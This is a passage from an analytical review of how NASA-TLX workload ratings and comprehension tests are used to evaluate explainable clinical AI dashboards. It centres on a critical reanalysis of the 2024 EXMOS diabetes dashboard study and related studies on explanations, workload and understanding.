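Reporting the six scales separately reduces this risk, and Hart considers the detail they provide one of the index's strengths. However, testing six scales makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, so researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons and should decide in advance which scales they expect to change.

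### What a single score can miss

People usually complete the NASA-TLX after a task, so they can report only what they remember, as Hart and Staveland acknowledged. They also have to reduce the whole experience to one number per scale. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that distinguishes peak, average, and accumulated load during a task. Ratings seem to reflect all three, in unknown proportions.

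A crowded screen might alarm a nurse for twenty seconds before she finds the panel she wants and works comfortably for half an hour. A summary view would help her most during those twenty seconds, but her task load ratings at the end might barely reflect them. Researchers could also ask for a rating after the first screen, though this would interrupt her.

A layered design may also move load from one scale to another. Suppose the redesign lowers the nurse's mental demand by 15 points, but the extra clicking raises temporal demand by 5 and frustration by 10. Her raw score would stay at 45, showing no benefit. With her original weights, her weighted score would fall from 59 to about 56, showing a small benefit. Neither overall score would show that temporal demand and frustration had risen.

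No agreed score marks the point at which load becomes too high. Hart called this point the "redline" and thought researchers were far from a useful one. The best available comparisons are averages from other studies. *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* (Hertzum, 2021) combined raw scores from 87 healthcare studies and found a mean of 49 in real clinical settings and 42 in laboratories. In real settings, the mean was 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians, so a score of 45 at work is well below the average for nurses and slightly above the average for physicians. These averages cover many kinds of clinical work and don't show how much load a dashboard may safely add.

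Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than a score of 60. It is also unclear which score corresponds to no load, since people who only had to wait scored 12.0 in one sample and 14.8 in another.

Some studies save time by asking about mental demand alone. The invented nurse would then score 70, compared with a raw score of 45 and a weighted score of 59 for the same task. A single rating of overall workload may be a reasonable measure, and Pahr and Di Bartolomeo mention research that supports one, but it is not comparable with the full index. Gong and colleagues therefore did not pool totals from modified questionnaires and combined only scales that matched.

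The same questions can produce different scores on a computer than on paper. In one of Hart and Staveland's tests, computer ratings averaged 7 points higher, although the pattern across tasks was almost identical. That gap is nearly three times the change in the raw score caused by the nurse's 15-point fall in mental demand.

### Recent criticism and replies

Babaei and colleagues make the most detailed recent case against using the index in HCI. They examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference in the field, and found that 20 compared the scales separately without calculating a total and 14 described modified scales. Only 14 explicitly reported using the raw version, and only two the weighted version. Most of the rest did not mention weighting. These are faults in how researchers use the questionnaire, and better reporting would fix many of them.

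The experiment tested the questionnaire itself. Ninety-eight people typed with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn, each for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. The hard group needed 11.81 highlights per character, against 5.64 in the easy group. A harder task should produce a higher score, but the hard group's mean raw score was 48, against 52 for the easy group. The difference was not statistically significant.

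This result is less damaging than it looks. Multiplying the number of highlights by their duration gives about 5.6 seconds per character in the easy version and 5.9 in the hard one, so the two groups typed at nearly the same speed and may have felt about equally loaded. Each person also used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Hart and Staveland had recommended giving participants examples or a reference task because they expected people to judge workload by comparison. Studies that show each group a different dashboard run the same risk and may find no difference in load even if the dashboards do differ.

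Taylor (2026) found in *Tipping the Scales* that the reversed performance scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers, and that the format of the scales and the rounding of answers affect the ratings. If the hypothetical nurse misread the scale's direction and marked 60 instead of 40, her raw score would rise by 3.3 points, which would more than cancel the redesign's 2.5-point benefit.

Other critics question how the index was developed and how its ratings are averaged. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an assessment for researchers in human-robot interaction, gives the index 38% on a checklist for developing questionnaires. It credits Hart and Staveland with defining workload but faults them for testing too few people for the number of questions. Averaging the ratings also assumes that equal steps on a scale represent equal changes in load. Hart and Staveland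 conceded that their numbers might not meet this condition. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) take this objection further in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. Babaei and colleagues suggest statistical tests that use only the order of the ratings.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the index and attribute its problems to shortcuts in how it is used. They argue that the full procedure takes little extra time with modern survey software, particularly since people need to choose weights only once for each type of task, and that the weights show where the load came from. But only seven people completed their long version, and although the study shows that weights change the score, it doesn't show that they make it more accurate.

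*Synthetic TLX* (2026) acknowledges the suspicion that researchers use the questionnaire out of habit, but maintains that its impact on HCI is beyond doubt. It has had that impact, but this isn't evidence that the questionnaire works. Its long use has produced many scores for comparison, and Hart and Staveland found a correlation of 0.83 between ratings of the same tasks four weeks apart. For dashboards, the questionnaire is probably most defensible for comparing two designs within one study, with the same wording, format and scoring for everyone, and with each participant trying both designs where possible.

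### Testing what people understand

Perceived understanding is easy to measure by asking people how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the system reaches its predictions". Measuring objective understanding requires questions with right answers. Researchers can ask someone to predict the model's output for a new patient, name the feature that contributed most to a prediction, or say which change would lower the risk score.

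Fair questions are hard to write. Someone guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A nurse may also answer "glucose" from her knowledge of diabetes without having looked at the explanation, so the most informative questions concern cases where the model departs from what a clinician would expect. The questions partly measure how quickly people can find things if the dashboard stays open during the test, and partly measure memory if it is closed. A test limited to facts in the summary view would favour a layered dashboard, because it would not cover the material that people had skipped.

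Perceived task load and understanding can change independently. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust the settings of an imaginary egg cooker with advice from an optimization program. Adding a bar chart, a list of rules or a text explanation to the advice increased participants' success and their self-rated understanding, and the study found no increase in task load. Their greater success is stronger evidence than their ratings that they had learned something they could use.

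A low load score is not evidence of comprehension, because people can find a task easy whether or not they understand what they read. For example, one nurse might read a clear summary and understand it, while another reads "High risk, mainly because of glucose" and is confident but wrong about the prediction's main cause. Their NASA-TLX scores could be identical, even on the performance scale, because both would think they had done well. A high score is ambiguous too, because some of the effort may have gone into learning how the model works. To distinguish these cases, researchers also have to test comprehension, including with questions whose answers appear only in the drill-down view.

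## The 2024 diabetes dashboard study: more explanation, higher task load

In their 2024 study of EXMOS, a diabetes dashboard, Bhattacharya and colleagues measured both task load and comprehension. In an experiment with 70 healthcare workers, task load rose with more explanation. They also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, a few of whom suggested layering the dashboard. Bhattacharya and colleagues' proposal to show a summary before the detail comes from this work, but nobody in the experiment or the interviews used a layered dashboard.

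### Fifteen minutes to improve a model

The 70 participants were healthcare assistants, paramedics, trainees and registered nurses who had treated or cared for people with diabetes. They watched tutorial videos, explored the system on their own, and then had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy above its initial 80% by editing its training data.

The researchers had chosen those data because of their faults, such as the abnormal zeros and unequal numbers of diabetic and non-diabetic patients. Participants could drop features, limit their ranges or choose automatic corrections. After each change, the system retrained the model and updated all the explanations. Participants could try as many versions as they liked, but had to finish on the most accurate one.

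Each person worked with one of three dashboards, assigned at random. The dashboards drew on five components:

| Component | What it showed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Key insights | The percentage of biased or extreme values in each feature | Data-centric |
| Data density distribution | A histogram of each feature | Data-centric |
| Data quality | A score for the training data as a whole | Data-centric |
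| Important risk factors | The features ranked by average SHAP value | Model-centric |
| Top decision rules | Surrogate rules separating diabetic from non-diabetic patients | Model-centric |

Twenty-five people had a dashboard with the three data-centric components, 27 had one with the two model-centric components, and 18 had a hybrid dashboard with all five on one screen. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes further figures on the full dashboard: the model's overall accuracy, how much it had changed since the last retraining, the size of the training data and the number of features.

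All five components gave global explanations, which suited people who were repairing a dataset but makes the results harder to apply to a nurse treating an individual patient. "Hybrid" here means a combination of data-centric and model-centric explanations, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding local explanations to global ones.

The hybrid dashboard also had both more panels and more kinds of explanation than the others. Five data-centric panels might have raised task load just as much. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how the first few panels affected task load.

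### How much higher the task load was

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX immediately after the task. The study materials list its six ratings but not the pairwise comparisons used to weight them, so the total scores were probably unweighted.

Since the scores did not follow a bell curve, the researchers used tests based on ranks. The Kruskal-Wallis test sorts everyone's scores from lowest to highest and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain:

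$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_{g} n_g\left(\bar{R}_g - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

$N$ is the total number of people, $n_g$ is the number in group $g$, and $\bar{R}_g$ is that group's average rank. With 70 people, every group would have an average rank of about 35.5 if the dashboards made no difference. Bhattacharya and colleagues reported H = 12.52 and p = .0019, so differences at least this large would occur in about two of every thousand experiments if the dashboards had no effect on task load. Their comparisons between pairs of groups imply an average rank of 50.1 for the hybrid group, well above 31.2 for the data-centric group and 29.7 for the model-centric group.

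The researchers ran this test on 11 outcomes. A strict correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .0045 (.05/11), and the p-value for task load is still below that.

To compare two groups at a time, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney test. It pairs each member of one group with each member of the other and counts how often one side has the higher score. With 25 people in the data-centric group and 18 in the hybrid group there are 450 pairs. The reported U of 109.5 means that the data-centric user had the higher task load in 109.5 of them, with ties counted as half, and the hybrid user in the other 340.5. The rank-biserial correlation turns these counts into an effect size:

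$$r = 1 - \frac{2U}{n_1 n_2} = 1 - \frac{2 \times 109.5}{25 \times 18} \approx 0.51$$

It is the share of pairs in which the hybrid user reported more load than the data-centric user, minus the share in which the data-centric user reported more. A value of 0 means that neither group tended to score higher, and 1 means that every hybrid user reported more load than every data-centric user. The table gives this value for all three pairs of groups.

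| Comparison | Pairs | First group's load higher | Second group's load higher | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and data-centric | 450 | 340.5 (76%) | 109.5 (24%) | 0.51 |
| Hybrid and model-centric | 486 | 390 (80%) | 96 (20%) | 0.60 |
| Data-centric and model-centric | 675 | 346 (51%) | 329 (49%) | 0.03 |

A randomly chosen hybrid user would have a higher score than a randomly chosen model-centric user about four times out of five. Researchers usually call effects of 0.51 and 0.60 large. But the groups were small, so both estimates are imprecise, and the true value behind the 0.51 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

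These effect sizes describe how consistently one group's scores exceeded another's, but not by how many points, so they can't show whether the hybrid dashboard raised task load above the averages Hertzum collected for healthcare work. Bhattacharya and colleagues plotted the six scales separately but reported significance tests only for the total. The rise could have come mainly from mental demand, time pressure or frustration, and a designer would respond differently to each.

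Task load was practically the same for data-centric users, who had three panels, and model-centric users, who had two, so it did not rise steadily with each extra panel. It may rise only beyond a certain amount of content, or people may find it hard to combine two kinds of explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### What the hybrid group did with the extra panels

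Hybrid users had a higher load but did better at the task. Sixteen of the 18 (88.8%) raised the model's accuracy above its starting level, compared with 59.25% of the data-centric group and 40% of the model-centric group.

Hybrid users also spent the most time with the explanations, measured by how long their mouse pointers rested on the dashboard (H = 12.92, p = .002). Average times for each component give a rough breakdown. Data-centric users hovered over their three components for about 64 seconds in all, while hybrid users spent about 79 seconds on the same three and another 55 seconds on the two model-centric ones. Most of the extra time therefore went on the added components, but hybrid users also spent slightly longer on each of the three shared ones. They clicked on every component less often than people who had it on a smaller dashboard.

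This pattern would be expected if hybrid users were reading and comparing panels, but a resting pointer is weak evidence of reading because someone may leave the mouse on a histogram while looking at something else.

The time limit may also have added to the load. Everyone had 15 minutes, but hybrid users had more to read, and time pressure is one of the six NASA-TLX scales. Hybrid users may also have worked harder because the extra information gave them more ideas to try. If so, part of their higher load came from doing the task well, and removing it might remove some of the benefit too.

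Bhattacharya and colleagues instead write that merging the two kinds of explanation "can initially overwhelm users", and that hybrid users recovered and then edited the data more quickly. But participants rated their task load only once, at the end, and hover time was a total for the session, so neither measure shows whether the strain came in the first minute or lasted throughout. The evidence for quicker editing is also weak. Hybrid users averaged 527 seconds on manual editing, against 635 for data-centric users and 680 for model-centric users, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = .29).

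### No detectable difference in understanding or trust

After the workload questionnaire, participants took a test of objective understanding and rated their own understanding and trust. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups (p = .67 for objective understanding and .85 for each of the other two). Bhattacharya and colleagues inferred that the extra load did not harm understanding or trust.

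The results don't support that inference. A test that finds no significant difference may have missed one, particularly in small groups. On objective understanding, the rank-biserial correlation between the hybrid and data-centric groups was about 0.06 in favour of the hybrid, with a margin of error of roughly 0.35 in either direction. The hybrid dashboard could therefore improve understanding substantially or reduce it moderately. The researchers had calculated that 17 people per group would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but with a margin this wide, a study with groups of about that size can't establish that two dashboards are equally well understood.

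The content of the test made a difference between the groups even harder to find. Seven of its eight questions were the same for everyone and covered topics such as what an accuracy of 82% means for 1,000 patients, how many features the model used, and which patients a filter would keep. Only the eighth concerned panels that some groups had and others lacked. Model-centric users had to name the second most important risk factor that patients can control, data-centric users had to identify a feature that could reduce accuracy, and hybrid users answered both questions for half a mark each. Each question came with a picture of the relevant part of the screen, so the test measured how well people could read the display more than what they had learned from using it for 15 minutes.

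The self-ratings had a similar limitation. Participants responded to statements such as "It is easy to follow what the system does", which someone might agree with after using any of the three dashboards. The lack of a difference is still mildly reassuring, because a dashboard that badly confused people would probably have scored lower somewhere.

### Who took part and who was left out

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22, nearly a quarter, for not answering all the questions or not completing the tasks. These exclusions matter because a demanding dashboard may itself cause people to give up. If the 92 were divided about equally, about 31 started with the hybrid dashboard, but only 18 remained in the results. Random assignment can also produce unequal groups by chance, so the small hybrid group doesn't prove that more of its members dropped out.

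If some participants dropped out, they may well have been the ones who found the task hardest. The measured load of the hybrid dashboard would then be too low, so the finding of higher load would, if anything, be understated. The reported success rate would also be too high. In the worst case, if 31 people started and everyone missing failed, the success rate would be only 52% (16 of 31).

The participants were also similar to one another. All came through the Faculty of Health Science at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, and 63 of the 70 were between 18 and 29. Although 54 had at least three years' experience in healthcare, the study provides little evidence about older clinicians, and the researchers did not recruit for physician roles.

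In this task too, "improving the model" meant only raising the accuracy figure on the screen. The dataset had only 768 patients, and the test cases were a fraction of those, so a few patients could decide whether the figure rose. People who retrain a model repeatedly and keep the best result will also sometimes get a higher figure by luck. Someone who excluded many patients to reach 82% might have produced a model that worked less well in a clinic. Bhattacharya and colleagues recognised part of this problem and recommended a warning when edits remove a large share of the training data.

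### Figures that do not agree

The published numbers contain several inconsistencies, and some of them affect how much weight the results can bear.

Bhattacharya and colleagues write that task load differed most significantly between the data-centric and hybrid groups (U = 96, p = .0007). But their results table gives those figures for the model-centric and hybrid groups, and gives U = 109.5 and p = .004 for the data-centric and hybrid groups. The table is probably right, because a U of 96 gives a p-value of .0007 for the sizes of the model-centric and hybrid groups (27 and 18), but about .0015 for those of the data-centric and hybrid groups (25 and 18).

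The improvement rates of 59.25% and 40% don't fit the stated group sizes of 25 and 27, respectively. They fit if the sizes are swapped, since 16 out of 27 is 59.26% and 10 out of 25 is 40%. Either the participant table reverses the sizes of the data-centric and model-centric groups, or the researchers divided by the wrong group size when calculating the percentages. If the sizes are reversed and the U values in the results table are correct, the two large effects on task load become 0.55 and 0.57 instead of 0.51 and 0.60. The hybrid group has the highest load in every case, so the main finding doesn't change.

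Two of the hybrid group's advantages over the data-centric group have weaker support than the results table indicates. The table lists U = 142.5 and p = .004 for final accuracy, and U = 313.5 and p = .003 for hover time on the dashboard. With groups of 25 and 18, those U values correspond to p-values of about .04 and .03, roughly ten times larger. Neither meets the .0167 threshold that the researchers set to allow for three comparisons. The task load difference between the same two groups does meet it when recalculated. The hybrid dashboard therefore fairly clearly felt more demanding than the data-centric one, but it is less clear that it helped people achieve a more accurate model. The hybrid group's lead over the model-centric group is secure on all three measures.

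That weakens the case for showing everything. If a dashboard with three panels does nearly as well as one with five and feels easier to use, a designer might leave two panels out instead of building a second layer for them.

### Where the idea of layering came from

The interviews involved 30 new participants from the same faculty, all but two of them under 30. Ten people saw each dashboard. A researcher demonstrated the system, the participant explored it for five minutes, and an interview followed. Sessions averaged about 35 minutes.

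Sixteen interviewees thought global model-centric explanations were not enough on their own. One pointed out that nurses already know glucose matters most in diabetes, so a chart ranking it first gives them nothing to act on. Another saw the accuracy rise after an edit but could not tell why. Eleven wanted local explanations as well, and one of them said that information about an individual patient would help plan that patient's care.

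Only three of the 30 participants favoured starting with abstract information and adding detail gradually. One proposed a step-by-step approach in which users "see very abstract information first" and go into the details if they are interested. The researchers classified this theme under data-centric explanations, so the three may not have been commenting on the whole dashboard.

Only three interviewees suggested layering, even though the interviewers asked everyone whether the information was easy to digest and navigate. Others may have liked the idea if someone had proposed it, and a good design idea can come from one person. A more serious limitation is that the interviewees had not done the 15-minute task or rated their task load, and only a third of them had seen the hybrid dashboard. Their suggestion was a reasonable guess about a problem that the researchers had measured in other people.

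Bhattacharya and colleagues turned the suggestion into a design guideline to show high-level information first and keep the explanations and technical details for later views. They also stated it with more certainty. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023), a technical report on the same experiment and interviews, lists the higher task load of the combined explanations among its findings and adds that an abstract summary in the initial view "can mitigate this". Neither the experiment nor the interviews tested that claim, so "might mitigate this" would have been accurate.

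The experiment gives some reason to doubt that layering would reduce task load, because the most successful group saw both kinds of explanation. If users need both to repair a dataset, layering might only postpone the load.

### The follow-up study

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) kept all five components together on one dashboard and varied how people could edit the data. This next experiment therefore did not settle the matter. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Half could edit the data only by hand, and the other half could only choose automatic corrections. Each person had ten minutes.

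Of those who edited by hand, 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those who used automatic corrections. The design was better than the earlier one because participants answered questions about understanding and trust both before and after the task. Objective understanding rose significantly among people who edited by hand (p = .019) but not among those who used automatic corrections (p = .093). However, the size of the improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .68), so these results are only weak evidence that editing by hand improved understanding more.

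Bhattacharya and colleagues measured accuracy, objective and perceived understanding, trust, clicks, hover time and the number of times people retrained the model. They also collected written comments, but they did not measure task load. They describe manual editing as requiring more effort, but their evidence is that people clicked more, which does not show that they found the work harder. Bhattacharya's overview of his doctoral research, *Towards Directive Explanations* (2024), mentions several further measures for the study of 74 people, including satisfaction with the explanations and usability, but not task load.

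In the 2025 paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues propose putting the explanation dashboard and the editing controls in the same view to make the system easier to use. This could save people from having to remember a histogram while they set a limit on another page, but it would also put more on the screen, whereas the earlier guideline on layering aimed to put less there. Each approach could suit different parts of the interface, and comparing the layouts using a workload questionnaire would help show where each works better.

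In all, 174 healthcare workers took part in the experiment, the interviews and the follow-up. Seventy of them rated their task load, and all 70 used a dashboard that showed all its explanations at once.

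## Other evidence on added explanations, workload and comprehension

Bhattacharya and colleagues found higher task load on their hybrid dashboard, but only in one experiment with an unusual task. Other researchers have added explanations to an AI system's advice and asked people how demanding the work felt. Their results include lower mental demand, higher stress and several cases of no clear change, so adding explanations does not always increase task load.

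### Four levels of explanation for breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 US clinicians who worked in breast cancer care, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as showing healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant tumour. They read ten images unaided and then 40 more with an AI system's advice, in four sets of ten, each with more explanation than the last.

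After each set, the clinicians answered two questions from the NASA-TLX on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". One asked about mental demand and the other about stress, which the full index treats as part of frustration. The researchers seem to have scored "very low" as 0. The table gives averages derived from the published results.

| Level | What the clinicians saw | Mental demand | Stress |
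|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI system's diagnosis | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| 2 | The diagnosis and the probability of each alternative | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| 3 | The same, with the suspected tumour's location | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 4 | The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | 1.61 | 1.29 |

Mental demand fell over the first three levels and rose slightly at the fourth, from 1.54 to 1.61. The rise is too small to support Rezaeian and colleagues' interpretation that overly detailed explanations require extra effort. In a group of 28, it amounts to two points in total, which could mean that two clinicians each moved up one step on the scale. None of the later levels differed significantly from the first (the smallest p-value was .26), and the researchers reported no test of the fourth level against the third.

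All the clinicians also saw the levels in the same order. They had each read 40 images by the start of the fourth level, so practice could explain why the task felt easier at first, and tiredness could explain why it then felt slightly harder. Varying the order between clinicians would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the explanations.

Stress rose significantly at the third level (p = .015), but this result is also fragile. The researchers made six comparisons, three for each question, and the result would not meet the .0083 threshold set by a strict correction. The pattern also doesn't suggest that stress simply rises with the amount of information, because the fourth level included everything in the third, but stress fell back to where it had been at the second. In their conclusion, the researchers attribute the extra stress to the AI system's confidence scores, but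 these first appeared at the second level, where the rise in stress was not significant.

The workload analysis leaves out the ten images that clinicians read unaided, so it can't show whether using the AI system was more demanding than working without it. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), reported that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

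### A cooking task in which mental demand fell

A larger experiment outside medicine points more clearly towards lower load. Chakraborty and colleagues asked 213 members of the public to cook soft-boiled eggs on the imaginary egg cooker. For the first three eggs, participants saw only a table of recommended settings, some deliberately slightly wrong. For the next three, they also saw an explanation of which settings to leave alone and how to adjust the others. They had up to five attempts at each egg, and succeeded with 29% of the eggs without explanations and 54% with them.

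Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each set of three eggs:

| Scale | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Physical demand | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Temporal demand | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Performance | 37.4 | 54.4 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Raw TLX, as published | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| Raw TLX, with performance reversed | 49.0 | 42.6 |

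Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but the published total fell by only 0.7 points, which probably understates the improvement. Higher numbers on the standard performance scale mean worse performance, but Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the rise from 37.4 to 54.4 as participants feeling more successful. That makes sense, since participants' success rate nearly doubled. However, the published totals are plain averages of the six ratings, so they count greater success as extra load. Reversing the performance ratings before averaging makes the total fall by 6.4 points, as the last row of the table shows. Testing whether that fall is statistically significant would require the individual answers.

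Some of the fall may reflect practice, because everyone cooked the first three eggs without explanations. The explanations also made the job easier, because people who knew that two settings needed no change had fewer left to try. A feature ranking on a clinical dashboard seldom narrows a nurse's choices so directly. The experiment shows that an explanation can save more effort than it takes to use, at least when it tells people what to do next.

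### Workload with other clinical AI tools

Research on explanations in healthcare has produced few results about cognitive load. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists one study linking load to an explanation's size and another linking it to structure. Only one paper had examined whether load affects how useful people find explanations. The reviewers had expected to find more such connections.

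Older experiments also had mixed results. Rezaeian and colleagues describe one by Herm, who used chest X-rays of patients with Covid-19 and found that cognitive load depended on the type of explanation. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found no significant difference in load between people given explanations and people given only an AI system's output.

The largest collection of workload results, the 2026 meta-analysis by Gong and colleagues, mostly covers ambient documentation tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, rather than dashboards. Its 21 studies included 2,885 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies tested ambient documentation tools, and all the pooled results come from these tools. In the two studies that reported comparable scales, temporal demand fell by 1.46 standard deviations and effort by 1.29. Mental demand also fell by 1.29, but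 with so few studies, the confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07.

These reductions provide little evidence of how a dashboard's explanations affect workload, because they came from tools that take over the task of drafting notes, whereas explanations give the clinician more to read.

Six of the remaining studies tested tools closer to a clinical AI dashboard, three for decision support and three for reading medical images. In a simulation with 44 physicians and nurses, the average NASA-TLX score was 57.1 with decision support for massive blood transfusions and 64.5 with a paper version. In a paediatric emergency department, the average rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced an AI system that warned of sepsis. Radiologists who began using a detection tool for prostate scans reported no significant change in workload, although their average reading time increased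 from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes.

Gong and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of a guideline app that 32 paediatric physicians tried in a simulation. In their table of studies, mental demand is 6.34 with the app and 11.8 without it, but in their discussion they say the app improved adherence to guidelines without lowering mental workload. They rate the evidence on decision support and on imaging tools as very low in certainty.

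Even if these six studies had consistent results, they would not show whether explanations add to workload. Gong and colleagues do not describe any of them as varying the explanations while keeping the AI system's advice the same. A new sepsis alert, for example, may raise workload because it interrupts people, is often false or needs checking each time, whatever explanation comes with it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

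Clinicians might accept a more demanding screen if it helped them make better decisions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies examined how explanations affected performance, usually measured as the share of correct decisions. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

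A count like this gives a large effect the same weight as a small one, and studies that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Still, designers can't assume that an added explanation will help clinicians enough to justify the time they spend reading it.

Jackson and colleagues collected results on attitudes, decisions and performance, but not on workload, so their review can't show whether the explanations that improved decisions were also easier to use. An explanation could also slow people down without changing their accuracy. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines this possibility directly among ophthalmologists.

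### Which explanations clinicians understand and can act on

Brown and colleagues studied comprehension by comparing three types of local explanation in a survey of 39 nurses and physicians from two US academic health systems. Each participant saw an attribution explanation, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order, for each of five synthetic patients whom the deterioration model had identified as high-risk. An attribution explanation scores each input's effect on the prediction, as SHAP does, although Brown and colleagues calculated the scores differently.

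Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five features they considered most important for the patient's risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the explanation (rated for each patient) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
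| Understood the explanation (rated at the end) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Understood the model better (rated for each patient) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average number of ranking changes | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Participants found all three types of explanation fairly understandable. When they rated explanations patient by patient, they rated attribution highest, but only by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. In the ratings at the end, rules scored almost as high as attribution, and the differences between types were no longer significant. Each participant had seen five rules by then, so they may have become used to reading them.

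Attribution explanations also showed the most features, an average of 5.6, while the counterfactuals changed 3.8 features and the rules had 3.8 conditions. The explanations with the most items were therefore, if anything, the easiest to understand, perhaps because a reader can take in each score separately but has to combine the conditions of a rule.

Most participants nevertheless wanted short explanations. Thirty of the 39 preferred to see only the top few features and their scores, and 32 of the 38 who answered a similar question about rules preferred a short list of conditions. Eighteen wanted several types of explanation together, including seven who wanted all three. Participants stated these preferences after a survey that took 48 minutes on average, and Brown and colleagues did not measure workload. Another 23 people started the survey but did not finish it. If some of them gave up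 because the explanations confused them, the ratings are too favourable.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, also asked whether clinicians could act on the explanations they were given. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each reviewed ten real Covid-19 cases. For each case, they saw predictions of whether the patient needed to be in hospital, along with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the variables depend on one another). They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was and how far it helped them make a proper decision.

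The SHAP charts were rated highest both for being easy to understand and for helping with the decision, and the Bayesian network was rated lowest on both. The two ratings were usually correlated, with coefficients above 0.45. The exception was the decision tree among emergency physicians, for whom the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant.

Bergomi and colleagues timed two of the clinicians while they thought aloud. Each averaged 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, 20 to 30 on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on the tree. The researchers use these times as a proxy for cognitive load, but a short time could mean either that an explanation was easy or that the reader had given up. Clinicians often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to follow. Time spent on the tree could also have gone into useful thought about the patient.

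Two clinicians independently rated each patient's explanations, and no pair reached the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement. Average ratings from ten people can therefore identify a display that most of them dislike, such as the Bayesian network, but they are a weak basis for predicting what suits a particular user.

### Perceived and tested understanding

All these results depend on clinicians' own judgments of how well they understood the explanations. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Bergomi and colleagues tested that understanding with questions that had right answers. The ranking changes in the US survey show that an explanation influenced people's behaviour, but not that they read it correctly, because a nurse who misread a chart could also change her ranking.

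The Italian results give some reason to be cautious about self-ratings. Bergomi and colleagues chose the patients so that half the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86% of predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 36 of every 50 wrong ones. They rated the explanations as understandable but still accepted these wrong predictions. However, "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these patients were probably borderline cases. The clinicians also judged each prediction only after seeing all three explanations, so nobody knows what they would have decided without them.

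Researchers in other studies also measured proxies for understanding instead of testing it directly. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules, and that nurses who did so more often were more satisfied. The researchers did not check whether the nurses interpreted the charts correctly. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, agreement that the recommendations were understandable rose from 3.38 to 3.92 on a five-point scale when people had explanations. The researchers acknowledge that cooking more eggs successfully may have made people feel that they understood more.

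Explanations do not reliably improve even perceived understanding. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared health professionals' responses to a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or sense of how the model had produced its recommendation.

The 2024 diabetes study measured both perceived and objective understanding and found no significant difference between dashboards in either, but this doesn't show that the two measures match. Researchers would need to check whether people who rate their own understanding highly also answer more test questions correctly. Until someone does this for clinical explanations, a rating such as 0.88 is best taken as a sign that clinicians are comfortable with a format.

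### Why the results differ

These studies probably disagree largely because they made different comparisons. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared more explanations with fewer. The ultrasound and egg-cooking experiments used AI advice without explanations as the baseline, while many of the studies in Gong and colleagues' review used work without AI. A tool can reduce workload compared with having no tool, even if its explanations increase workload compared with advice alone.

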